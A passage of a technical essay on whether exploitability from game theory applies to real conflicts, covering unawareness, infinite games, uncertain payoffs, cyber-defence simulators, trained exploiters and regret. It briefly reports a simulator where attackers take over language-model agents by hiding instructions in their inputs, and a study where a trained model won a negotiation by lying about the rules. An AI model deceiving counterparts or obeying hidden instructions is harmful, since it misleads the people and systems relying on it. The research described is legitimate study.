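If the opponent had a throw that beat everything, the player would lose a point every round. The game value would be −1, so every strategy would have an exploitability of zero, including always throwing rock. Exploitability would still be well defined, but it would give no reason to choose one strategy over another.

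Limiting what unknown throws can do makes a useful bound on losses possible. If every new throw must lose to at least one of the three old ones, the uniform strategy loses at most 1/3 of a point per round on average, however many new throws there are. Without such a limit, the only bound is the worst payoff in the game, which the player knew before choosing a strategy.

Lisý and Bowling measured the same effect in poker. Their program kept all hands distinct but used only four actions: folding, calling, betting the pot and betting everything. An opponent limited to the same four actions could win at most 90 mbb per hand from it. They then let LBR, the one-step-ahead attacker, choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, ranging from a twentieth of the pot to everything. The program treated each bet of a different size as one of its own sizes and lost 2,403 mbb per hand, which is almost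 27 times the earlier maximum and more than three times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

Interpreting each bet by choosing at random between similar sizes reduced the loss only to about 1,981 mbb per hand. LBR still won 1,849 mbb per hand when limited to five of the 56 bet sizes: the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

The figure of 90 did not reflect this weakness. Lisý and Bowling could find it because they could use the rules of poker to identify the bets the program's designers had left out. Military planners can solve a model of a war just as thoroughly, but nobody can give them a list of what the model omits. They may never have thought of a new weapon or an undiscovered software flaw. Game theorists call this unawareness, and distinguish it from considering a possibility and judging it unlikely. People can know that they have such gaps without being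 able to say what is in them. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, by Halpern and Rêgo, gives the example of a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist.

Libratus could respond well to a bet its abstraction had left out, because the rules of poker specified exactly what the bet did. A defender who detects a new kind of cyber attack may not learn how it works or what else it can do.

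### Moves without a limit

Even with a complete description of the possible moves, the minimax theorem can fail if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number and the larger number wins, with ties going to the first player. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, uses this game as the standard example of such a failure.

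Whatever strategy the first player commits to, the second can find a number that the first will almost never reach. For example, suppose the first player names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. An opponent who names 11 loses only if the first player names 11 or more, which happens once in 1,024 rounds. Naming a larger number makes the risk as small as the opponent likes. The same argument works against any strategy the second player commits to. If *u* is the first player's probability of winning, then

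$$\sup_x\,\inf_y\,u(x,y)=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \inf_y\,\sup_x\,u(x,y)=1$$

"Sup" and "inf" are the highest and lowest results a player can get arbitrarily close to, even if no strategy reaches them exactly. Von Neumann's theorem shows that the two sides are equal in finite games, but in this game they are as far apart as possible. The game therefore has no value to subtract from, so exploitability is undefined. Strategies can't be usefully compared by their worst cases either, because every strategy's worst case is almost certain defeat.

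A limit on the numbers would solve the problem. If nobody may go above 1,000, neither player can do better than naming 1,000. But a strategy that is perfect for an assumed limit can fail completely when the true limit is slightly higher. A player who always names 1,000 loses every time to an opponent who names 1,001.

No real conflict has exactly this structure, because budgets, weapons and time are finite. The example is more relevant to contests in which each side tries to outdo the other without knowing how far the other can go. Holzman proved that every win-lose game without a value contains a copy of the larger-number game, so a win-lose game can lack a value only if it allows this kind of endless escalation.

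A game may also have no equilibrium when players can divide resources ever more finely and payoffs are not simply wins and losses. Ganzfried (2020) points out in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games* that many real choices concern amounts of time, money or space, and that Nash's existence proof doesn't cover games with a continuous range of choices. One example is the Blotto game, which researchers often use to model national security. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Sending slightly more troops can turn a defeat into a victory, so payoffs jump, and this can leave the game without an equilibrium.

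In 1957 the mathematicians Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe described a version with no value. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and the second commander has another half unit permanently stationed on the second battlefield. Even this small, fully specified game has no equilibrium in ordinary randomised strategies, and no close approximation to one.

### Payoffs that nobody can check

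Suppose a company's only security analyst can watch just one of two servers at a time. An attacker picks a server and succeeds if the analyst is watching the other one. If the company loses 1 from a break-in on either server, the analyst should watch each server half the time, which limits the average loss to 0.5.

Now suppose that a break-in on the second server would actually cause a loss of 4. The analyst should then watch that server four fifths of the time, which limits the average loss to 0.8 whichever server the attacker chooses. The old plan of dividing time equally would lose an average of 2 to an attacker who always chose the second server. Its exploitability rises from 0 to 1.2 because someone revised the damage estimate, although neither side can do anything new.

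Such estimates often have little basis. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to cyber defence. They call the numbers in one common group of models "unitless and arbitrary", and cite a model in which a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a break-in. They also say that, to their knowledge, practitioners hardly use game theory.

*HackAttack* (Ferragut, Brady and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes the payoffs in earlier cyber games as "very difficult to validate". In the paper's own game, two attackers compete for ten computers, and whoever controls more after 20 rounds wins. That gives the game a clear payoff, but a real attacker who wants one file may not care about controlling the most computers.

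A defender can work out a security level without knowing the attacker's payoffs, as long as it can list the possible attacks and value the damage. The analyst who watches the second server four fifths of the time limits the company's average loss to 0.8 whatever the attacker wants, because the calculation uses only the company's own losses. Collins and colleagues think a defender could measure its own costs but would find it much harder to learn the attacker's costs and benefits. Predicting the attack, however, requires knowing what the attacker wants.

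Defenders also often don't know what has already happened. Collins and colleagues note that many models let the defender observe the state of the network, although in practice it can be hard to tell whether an attacker has taken over a computer. In HackAttack, a player present on a computer notices another player's attack on it only 20 per cent of the time, and attempts to identify its weaknesses 5 per cent of the time.

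Because the rules give these probabilities, HackAttack is fully specified. Ferragut and colleagues still couldn't calculate the opponent's best moves, because they would have had to consider every combination of accounts and attack tools the opponent might have. Instead, they tried one program that assumed the opponent would move at random and another that planned as though the opponent would do nothing. When the players knew very little about each other, ignoring the opponent often worked better, partly because the program could then plan further ahead. Neither program looks for the worst case, which they couldn't calculate even in a game with ten computers.

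### Interests that partly coincide

In a zero-sum game, the opponent who gains the most also does the most harm, but this is often false in a real conflict. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that one side's loss in a conflict is commonly not the other's gain.

The economist Thomas Schelling built his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on this objection to zero-sum models. He argued that most conflicts are also bargaining situations, because both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes. Two nuclear powers can be rivals and still both prefer almost anything to a nuclear war. Schelling treated completely opposed interests as a special case that is rare even in war.

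As an example, two states in a dispute can each press their claim or yield. The table gives the first state's payoffs, and the second state's are the same with the roles reversed.

| First state's choice | Second state yields | Second state presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Press | +1 | −10 |

The maximin strategy is to always yield, which guarantees at least −1. A state that always yields is unexploitable when measured against the security level, but an opponent who knows it will yield can easily take advantage of it by pressing every time and collecting 1.

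Schelling was especially interested in commitment. If the first state visibly removes its own option to back down, the second does better to yield and lose 1 than to press and lose 10. The first state therefore gains by announcing its strategy. This can't happen in a finite two-player zero-sum game, because an announced strategy can never guarantee more than the game value. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also summarises his point that even a reputation for irrationality can make an opponent back down. Commitment is dangerous because both states lose 10 if each commits before learning what the other has done.

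*AI Arms and Influence* also reports simulated nuclear crises between language models. GPT-5.2 was so predictably restrained that it encouraged aggression, much as a state that always yields would. Gemini tried to use its reputation for unpredictability, but this created distrust and worked less well than Claude's more calculated signalling. These simulations are weak evidence about governments, but they show that restraint can fail against an opponent who comes to expect it.

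In other conflicts, the cautious choice is to attack. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which two players repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, until one of them attacks. The best outcome for a player is to attack a passive opponent, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while passive. Attacking at once is the only way to rule out the worst outcome. But if both players do this, the result is mutual attack, which both like less than peace.

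Common-interest games, in which one outcome is best for everyone, are at the opposite extreme from zero-sum games. According to *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), researchers first studied common-interest games to understand Cold War politics. Most real disputes lie between the two extremes, and the gap between a player's security level and what the player could reasonably achieve depends on where the dispute lies.

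Deterrence can also remove the equilibrium from an otherwise ordinary contest model. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) adds a deterrence condition to the Blotto game. Whether deterrence succeeds depends on the probabilities the players use as well as the moves they draw. In an ordinary game, the payoff from a randomised strategy is the average of the payoffs from its moves, and the minimax theorem depends on this property. When a small change in the probabilities can suddenly cause deterrence to fail, the property no longer holds, and an equilibrium may not exist.

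### Changing participants, single contests and unequal starts

Collins and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the cyber models they reviewed have only two players, usually an attacker and a defender. A real defender may not know how many attackers there are, since one attacker can use many network addresses and several attackers can help each other.

As in the three-player games, a player can still calculate a security level by treating everyone else as a single opponent. But if participants may change sides, the player has to count allies as possible enemies. A country whose defence depends on an ally's bases, for example, has to assume that the ally may close them or even let the enemy use them. Each additional participant who might join the other side can lower the security level but never raise it. Planning for every betrayal at once may make the security level too low to help choose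 a strategy.

Poker players can reduce the effects of luck and unequal positions by playing many hands and alternating seats, but countries usually cannot refight a war from the other side. Exploitability doesn't require this repetition to be defined. An average over possible outcomes makes sense even for a single decision if the payoffs correctly describe how much each outcome matters, including the player's attitude to risk. Luck can still decide the result, as it can in a single hand of poker.

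Attitudes to risk can also turn a contest that looks zero-sum into one that isn't. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a war over a province. Every square kilometre one country gains is one the other loses, but if both would rather have half the province for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, both are better off dividing it peacefully than fighting.

As in poker, a perfect strategy can't make up for an unequal start. In Sion and Wolfe's game, the second commander has an extra half-unit, so the first can at best win one battlefield and lose the other. A country may have an exploitability of zero and still be likely to lose a war, even to an opponent that is making serious mistakes.

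### Strategies that nobody can freeze

LBR needs full access to a program's strategy, which stays fixed during the test. In the main tests, LBR played 100,000 hands, with each deal played from both seats.

An army can't give this kind of access. Its commanders don't know exactly how they would respond to every situation, and asking them may change the answer. They learn from each engagement, and nobody can return them to their earlier state. An enemy can study their habits and look for weaknesses, but this only tests the strategy they used at the time.

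The definition also assumes a complete strategy to measure. A poker program has one, even if it calculates each part only when needed. A government may have plans for some crises but no settled response to others. Exploitability might apply to whatever the government would do in those other crises, but nobody, including the government, can say what that is.

Computer programs used in real conflicts would be easier to copy and test, if their owners allowed it. But a tester with a frozen copy of the program would still need a game in which to search for a best response to it.

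### Is every conflict just a very large game?

One reply is that people, resources and time are limited, so any conflict has only finitely many possible courses and is therefore a finite game, even if nobody can write it down. Uncertainty about the opponent's moves or aims is no obstacle in principle. Game theorists can add a chance move at the start that decides what kind of opponent the player faces, just as the deal in poker decides the opponent's hidden cards. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of representing doubts about "what game is being played" as uncertainty inside a larger game.

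Collins and colleagues recommend a version of this for cyber defence. Their models would specify a "game space", a collection of possible sets of players, actions and payoffs. For example, a defender might allow for one, two or three attackers and learn from experience how many there are.

The reply is partly right. If a conflict is a finite zero-sum game between two sides, it has a value, and every complete strategy has an exploitability, even if no one can calculate it. But assuming the conflict is such a game would restore only some of the missing conditions.

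| Missing condition | Effect on exploitability | If someone could write down the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Known actions | Defined, but the player cannot calculate it | Possible to calculate if the game is small enough |
| A limit on actions | Can be undefined, as in the larger-number game | Defined, if the list of actions is finite and the game is two-player zero-sum |
| Known payoffs | Changes with each estimate of the payoffs | Depends on whether the payoffs in the game are right |
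| Opposed interests | A poor guide to what an opponent can gain | No change |
| Two fixed sides | Replaced by a security level against everyone else | No change, and the level may be very low |
| A strategy that stays fixed | Impossible to measure reliably | No change |

The rules of chess are fully known, so a longer search brings a program closer to perfect play, even though nobody knows what result perfect play would produce. In an open-ended conflict, a longer search improves the strategy only for the model being searched. Lisý and Bowling's full-card program was close to perfect for its four actions, but more calculation with those actions would not have prepared it for others.

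A larger model also needs probabilities that may have no basis. In poker, they come from the deck. But suppose a rock-paper-scissors player thinks the opponent has the well with probability *q*. The strategy with the best worst-case average is still the uniform one if *q* is below 1/3, but throws paper 4/9 of the time if *q* is above 1/3. The model gives an exact answer for every *q*, but the player can't work out *q* from the game. A player who had never thought of the well would not have included *q* in the model. Game spaces have the same weakness, because someone must first think of all the possible sets of players, actions and payoffs.

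Different finite models of the same continuous conflict can also give different values. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) study finite versions of Sion and Wolfe's game in *All Games Have Equilibria*. A commander scores 1 for each battlefield won and −1 for each one lost. The first commander averages −0.6 when both can divide their forces equally finely, but about −0.67 when the second can send an amount slightly closer to half a unit than the first can. Making the divisions finer doesn't remove this difference. The value therefore depends on who can divide forces more precisely, which the continuous model leaves out.

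Khan and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to support the reply in its strongest form. If players may use a more general kind of randomised strategy, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, even with infinitely many players and actions. With such a strategy, for example, a player can be certain to name some whole number while giving each particular number a probability of zero. Two players who both do this in the larger-number game are in equilibrium.

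But this equilibrium doesn't guarantee either player any particular average payoff. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the same pair of strategies is compatible with every average payoff from −1 to 1. When Khan and colleagues approximate the game with larger and larger finite versions, the result is a certain win, a tie or a certain loss, depending on which player is better at naming large numbers.

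Calculation is another obstacle. Li and colleagues note that even approximating an equilibrium is computationally hard in general for games with three or more players, and for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Better computers and algorithms may reduce this problem of size, but they can't supply missing actions or reliable payoffs.

The reply is most useful when people can isolate a small part of a conflict. Li and colleagues describe ARMOR, a program that has scheduled random checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard uses to assign patrols in several ports. An airport has a known number of roads, and its police repeatedly choose where to put checkpoints. Game theory can help them avoid a pattern an attacker could learn, but a calculation about road checkpoints offers no guarantee against someone who arrives another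 way.

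## What could stand in for exploitability outside formal games?

Researchers have several partial substitutes for exploitability in conflicts that don't meet its conditions. Each covers only some opponents, and some guarantee very little.

| Substitute | Opponents it covers | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium among players unaware of some moves | Opponents as each player imagines them | Nobody gains by changing strategy in the game they believe they are playing | Moves the player has not thought of |
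| A range of possible payoffs | Anyone limited to the listed moves | A limit on losses for every payoff in the range | Other moves, and payoffs outside the range |
| Exploitability in a simulator | Simulated attackers with the aims the model gives them | A limit on what either side gains by switching to another tested program | New programs, other aims and the simulator's own errors |
| Trained exploiter | Opponents that the training can find | Proof of a weakness if it succeeds | Every weakness the training misses |
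| Deliberate rule changes | A fixed group of opponents | Nothing beyond the cases tested | Changes that nobody tried |
| Low regret | Any opponent, over many rounds | Nearly the result of the best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | How the opponent would have reacted to different play |

### Equilibria for players who have not thought of every move

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) extends game theory to players who don't know all the possible moves. In its main example, player A moves first and can go down or across. If A goes down, the game ends and each player gets 1. If A goes across, player B then chooses between the same two directions. A gets 2 and B gets 3 if B goes down, while A gets nothing and B gets 2 if B goes across.

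If both players know this, one equilibrium is for A to go across and B to go down. But suppose A doesn't know that B can go down. A expects to get nothing by going across, so A goes down and settles for 1.

Halpern and Rêgo model such situations with augmented games. An augmented game is a game tree that also records which courses of play the player is aware of at each decision. This awareness can grow during play. For example, B might learn from A's move across that going down is possible. The full model needs one augmented game for the actual situation and one for each picture of it that a player might have. It also specifies which game each player believes they are playing at each decision.

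Nobody can plan for moves they have never thought of. In a companion paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) compare a strategy to a program that plays the game for someone. A player who discovers a new move has to write a new program. Their model therefore gives each player a separate strategy for each game the player might believe they are playing. These strategies form a generalized Nash equilibrium if each is a best response within the game its player believes they are playing.

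Now suppose both players know every move, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B doesn't know going down is an option for B. An unaware B would go across, and an aware B would go down. Going across therefore gives A an average of 2(1 − *p*), compared with 1 for going down, so A goes across if *p* is below 1/2. If *p* is above 1/2, A goes down and both players get 1, even though B knew about the move that would have made both better off.

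For every *p* there is also an equilibrium in which B plans to go across even when aware of the better move. A responds by going down, so B never carries out this plan and loses nothing by having it. Rêgo and Halpern rule out such plans with a stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires sensible choices even at points the players don't expect to reach.

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. They combine all the augmented games into one large ordinary game that begins with a chance move selecting one of them. A player who might believe in three different games becomes three players. The equilibria of this combined game correspond exactly to the generalized equilibria of the original.

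However, the existence of an equilibrium doesn't make anyone safe, because each strategy only has to be a best response in the game its player believes in. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has never heard of the well, an extra throw that beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The player chooses among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the opponent always throws the well. This is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the player expects to break even and loses an average of 1/3 of a point per round.

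Halpern and Rêgo's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists even if the players disagree about the payoffs or have completely different ideas of the game. Such an equilibrium therefore can't protect players from their mistakes about the game.

Rêgo and Halpern's companion paper shows how weak the requirement is. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some reasonable belief about what the others will do. The paper shows, in essence, that in games where each player makes a single choice, every rationalizable strategy belongs to a generalized equilibrium of some suitable game. Always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors is as exploitable as a strategy can be, but it is rationalizable, because rock is the best reply to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock.

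### Allowing for an unknown move

When a player suspects that the opponent has an unknown move, Halpern and Rêgo represent it with a virtual move, a placeholder in the player's picture of the game. The player guesses what would happen after it, or just what the payoffs would be. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that searches a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. In war, a side that suspects the enemy has an unknown technology might seek peace.

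A virtual move helps only if the guess is reasonably good. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player suspects that the opponent has a fourth throw. A player who correctly guesses what the well does can still limit the average loss to 1/9. But suppose the player guesses that the new throw beats paper and scissors and loses to rock. The strategy with the best worst case would then seem to be rock 4/9 of the time, scissors 3/9 and paper 2/9. Against an opponent who always throws the well, the player's average result is

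$$\tfrac{2}{9}-\tfrac{4}{9}-\tfrac{3}{9}=-\tfrac{5}{9}$$

A player who ignored the suspicion and threw uniformly would lose only 1/3.

The full model also includes the actual game, with all the moves the players have missed. Halpern and Rêgo assume an omniscient modeller who can describe that game. A historian may be able to describe it for a past surprise attack, but a government that fears a future attack cannot.

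### Guarantees over a range of payoffs

If the moves are known but the payoffs aren't, a player can look for a strategy that does acceptably well over a range of payoffs. For example, the security analyst from earlier can watch only one of two servers. The company loses 1 from a break-in on the first server and *L* from a break-in on the second, where *L* is between 1 and 4. If the analyst watches the second server with probability *s*, the average loss is *s* when the attacker chooses the first server and (1 − *s*)*L* when the attacker chooses the second.

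The earlier plan, watching the second server 80 per cent of the time, limits the average loss to 0.8 for every *L* in the range, and no other plan has a lower limit. But if *L* is actually 1, the analyst could have limited the loss to 0.5. The analyst may therefore prefer a plan that is never far from the best one for the true *L*. If *L* were known, the best plan would limit the loss to *L*/(1 + *L*), so the exploitability of any other plan is

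$$\max\{\,s,\;(1-s)L\,\}-\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Setting *s* to 0.74 minimizes the highest exploitability over the range. Exploitability is then 0.24 when *L* is 1 or 4, and lower when *L* is in between.

Neither plan is reliable if the true value of *L* lies outside the range. If *L* is actually 10, the average loss can reach 2 with the first plan and 2.6 with the second, while the best plan for that value would have limited it to about 0.91.

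Exploitability can also be bounded in any finite two-player zero-sum game. If every payoff in a model is within τ of the true payoff, a strategy that is unexploitable in the model has a true exploitability of at most 2τ. This is because the true game value is at most τ higher than the model's, and the strategy's true worst-case result is at most τ lower than its worst case in the model.

This bound is often very loose. If the analyst assumes that *L* is 2.5, the middle of the range, the error may be as large as 1.5, so the bound is 3, but the resulting plan's actual exploitability is never more than about 0.34.

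### Exploitability inside a simulator

Researchers in cyber defence often have a program that simulates a network but no table of payoffs. They estimate each payoff by running an attacker program against a defender program many times and averaging the results. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies how to find an equilibrium from such estimates with fewer simulations.

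The usual method starts with a few attackers and defenders, simulates every pairing, and finds an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. It then trains a new attacker and a new defender as best responses to that equilibrium, adds them to the table, and repeats. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the pairings that seem to matter most for the equilibrium and predict the rest with a trained model.

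Exploitability here is the most that either side could gain by switching to another program. In the main tests, on artificial games with 21 strategies a side, the method could simulate only 5 per cent of the pairings in each round. After 12 rounds, exploitability was 2.4 per cent of the payoff range in one game and 8.2 per cent in a version of Colonel Blotto. Choosing pairings at random and using a constant for the missing results gave 11.3 and 29.3 per cent respectively. Simulating every pairing gave 3.6 and 4.5 per cent.

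The 2τ bound is of little use for this method, because a single bad prediction about an irrelevant pairing can make τ large. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which weights each error by how often the opponent uses the program concerned. Let *q*ⱼ be the probability that the equilibrium attacker uses program *j*, and let *e*ᵢⱼ be the error in the defender's estimated payoff when defender *i* meets attacker *j*. If the estimated game is solved exactly, then

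$$\text{defender's gain from switching}\;\le\;2\max_i\sum_j q_j\,|e_{ij}|$$

An error about an attack that the equilibrium attacker never uses therefore does not affect the defender's bound. A similar bound applies to the attacker. Across 240 runs on the artificial games, the tightest version of the new bound averaged a quarter of the 2τ bound.

The formula contains the errors themselves, so calculating it requires the true payoffs. The paper's analysis says that the new bounds therefore can't serve as certificates, but its conclusion says that they "need no access to the true payoffs".

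Lanier and colleagues give a separate certificate that uses only simulated results. It assumes that any untested alternative would earn the maximum possible payoff. For example, suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, the equilibrium defender earns 0.6, and nobody has simulated one alternative defence against the equilibrium attacker. The certificate must then allow for a gain of 0.4. If simulations show that the alternative earns only 0.58, it offers no gain over the equilibrium defence and no longer adds to the total. The certificate also allows for random variation between runs.

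Removing all dependence on predictions means simulating every program against each program the opponent uses in equilibrium. If there are *n* programs on each side and each equilibrium strategy uses *k* of them, this takes 2*nk* − *k*² pairings. In one artificial game, *n* was 21 and *k* was 2, so 80 of the 441 pairings were enough. In Colonel Blotto, *k* was 12, so 360 were needed.

Lanier and colleagues ran their cyber tests on two simulators. One was CyGym, and the other models a network of language-model agents that an attacker can take over by hiding instructions in what they read. The tests measured exploitability only within fixed groups of six and seven programs a side, so a newly trained attacker could do better in the same simulator. A real attacker could also do something the simulator doesn't include. The bounds limit errors in estimating the simulator's payoffs, but they don't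 measure how well the simulator matches a real network.

The measure can also miss large losses when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. Suppose the attacker in the two-server example values both servers equally, while the company loses 1 on the first and 4 on the second. In equilibrium, the analyst watches each server half the time and the attacker chooses the first server 80 per cent of the time. Neither can gain by switching, so exploitability in this sense is zero, yet the company still loses 0.8 on average.

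But an attacker who always chooses the second server succeeds just as often and raises the company's average loss to 2. The earlier plan of watching that server 80 per cent of the time would have prevented this. An equilibrium protects the company only if the attacker behaves as the model predicts.

### Exploiters trained to negotiate

Researchers can try to train a best response when they can't calculate one. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split in which two language models repeatedly divide ten coins.

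At the start of each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players send each other a message, then ask for a number of coins at the same time. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Their combined score is highest when they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 a round.

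The security level of this game is five coins, worth 27.5 on average. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five. No strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent who always asks for ten leaves the player with at most five.

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent. Averaged over three runs, its reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Sometimes the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

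The researchers also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages reciprocity. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the weight on the agent's action at time *t* becomes

$$A_t+\beta\gamma B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

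Here *A* is the agent's own advantage, *B* is the opponent's, β sets the strength of the second term, and γ gives recent rounds more weight. Training favours actions that help the opponent if the agent has been doing well, which makes the sum positive, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has been doing badly, which makes the sum negative.

When Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiters on average learned to cooperate over eight runs. The frozen agents retaliated when an opponent played greedily and became generous again when the opponent did, so the exploiters did best by cooperating.

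The result is encouraging but has several limits. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents, which are also hard to exploit because they never concede anything. All three runs on another model family, Olmo, broke down. The main agents averaged 41.6 against copies of themselves and 26.2 against greedy agents, which was slightly below the security level of 27.5.

An exploiter of this kind also seeks its own profit, and the most profitable strategy may not be the one that harms the other agent most. An opponent who only wanted to do harm could ask for all ten coins every round, even though it would earn more by cooperating. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games, and don't claim one.

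### Why a failed exploiter proves little

Trained exploiters have found serious weaknesses even in agents designed to resist them. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tested several training methods on the video game Street Fighter, with both players using the same character. One method, league training, builds a large population of agents, some of which train only to beat the main ones.

Ding froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiters beat the league-trained agents 94 per cent of the time, whichever side of the screen they played on. They beat agents from the other multi-agent methods 88 to 100 per cent of the time, and the agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents 99 per cent of the time. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks.

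A perfect player would win about half the time here, so the league-trained agents were far from unexploitable. But they were strong against ordinary opponents. According to Ding's ratings, the best left-side league agent should beat the best right-side agent trained by simple independent learning about 95 per cent of the time. Yet exploiters beat the league agent 94 per cent of the time and the independently trained agent 91 per cent.

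If the exploiters had failed, their failure would not have shown that the agents were safe, any more than LBR's failures did in poker. A failed search is evidence only to the extent that it would have found a weakness if there were one. Suppose a weakness exists with probability *w*, and the search would find it with probability *d*. After a failure, the probability that a weakness exists is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d)+(1-w)}$$

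Suppose the probability that a strategy has a weakness, *w*, is 0.9, and the chance that a search finds a weakness if one exists, *d*, is 0.5. A failed search then lowers the probability of a weakness only to about 0.82. Repeating the search may add little, since the same algorithm may miss the same weakness again. Outside games small enough to solve, researchers usually don't know *d*.

Testing against a fixed list of opponents takes fewer resources but gives even less assurance. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) train language models to avoid losing to scripted adversaries in games that include Kuhn poker, auctions and negotiation. They measure the adversaries' average payoff above a fair baseline, and acknowledge that this is not true worst-case exploitability.

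Two of their models reached zero on this measure in Kuhn poker, but an opponent outside the list might still have beaten them. Averaging can also hide a weakness to an opponent on the list. A player who always throws rock scores zero against a list of constant scissors and constant paper, because the win and the loss cancel, but would lose every round to an attacker who chose paper.

### Changing the rules on purpose

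All these tests keep the rules fixed. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules without letting the agents adapt. They tested 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round, under 20 changes to the payoffs. They also tested 10 agents for heads-up Texas hold'em under five rule changes, such as reordering the ranks of hands, swapping players' private cards and restricting bets.

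The researchers ran a tournament in which every agent played every other, first under the normal rules and then under each change. They scored the prisoner's dilemma by the proportion of games won and poker by the share of the money. An agent's robustness is its average score under each change. The impact of a change is the average amount by which it moves the scores:

$$\text{impact}\;=\;\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\bigl|\,S^{\text{new}}_{ij}-S^{\text{old}}_{ij}\,\bigr|$$

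Here *n* is the number of agents and *S*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s score against agent *j*. With 30 agents, the formula averages 870 scores from 435 pairings. Kejriwal and colleagues report that robustness varied widely among agents, and that some changes severely disrupted the rankings.

This is one of the few methods that tests what happens when a designer's assumptions are wrong, but it measures agents only against each other. The two scores in each pairing add up to one, so the average score is always 0.5, before and after any change. If the rules change so that straights beat flushes, and all ten poker agents misplay flushes in the same way, their scores may hardly move, even though an opponent who knew the new rule could win a great deal from all of them.

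Scoring the prisoner's dilemma by wins also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. Two players who always cooperate earn more than two who always defect, but neither pair has a winner.

The test covers only changes the researchers thought of, and only opponents as unprepared as the agent. In a real conflict, the opponent may have introduced the change and prepared for it.

### Regret guarantees

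A player can also try to keep regret low during the conflict. Low regret means that, over many rounds, the player does nearly as well on average as the best single action would have done against the moves the opponent made. Regret matching, the rule behind CFR, guarantees this in a repeated game against any opponent, even one who adapts.

The guarantee can hold even if the opponent has a move the player has never thought of. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent keeps throwing the well, the player can see that paper would have won and soon throws it more often. Let *û* be the player's average payoff, *ȳ* the opponent's actual mix of moves, and ε the player's average regret. Then

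$$\hat u\;\ge\;\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;v-\varepsilon$$

where *v* is the value of the true game, including the well. The second inequality holds because no mix of the opponent's moves can keep a best response below the game value. The player's long-run average is therefore at least about −1/9, the same as for a perfect player who knew about the well from the start.

The player must be able to tell what each of their own actions would have earned, and the contest must last long enough for them to learn. For this game, the CFR bound implies that average regret falls to 0.1 within about 1,200 rounds. A defender facing thousands of minor intrusions might get that many rounds, but a country fighting a single war does not.

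A more basic problem is that regret calculations take the opponent's moves as given. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move.

A player who defects for 100 rounds earns 5 in the first and 1 in each of the others, or 104 in total. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and against those same moves constant cooperation would have earned only 3. The player therefore has no regret. But if the player had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

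The calculation even penalizes the better strategy. When a player cooperates for all 100 rounds, the opponent does too. Constant defection would have earned 500 points against those same moves, so the player's regret is 2 points a round, even though defecting would have ended the opponent's cooperation.

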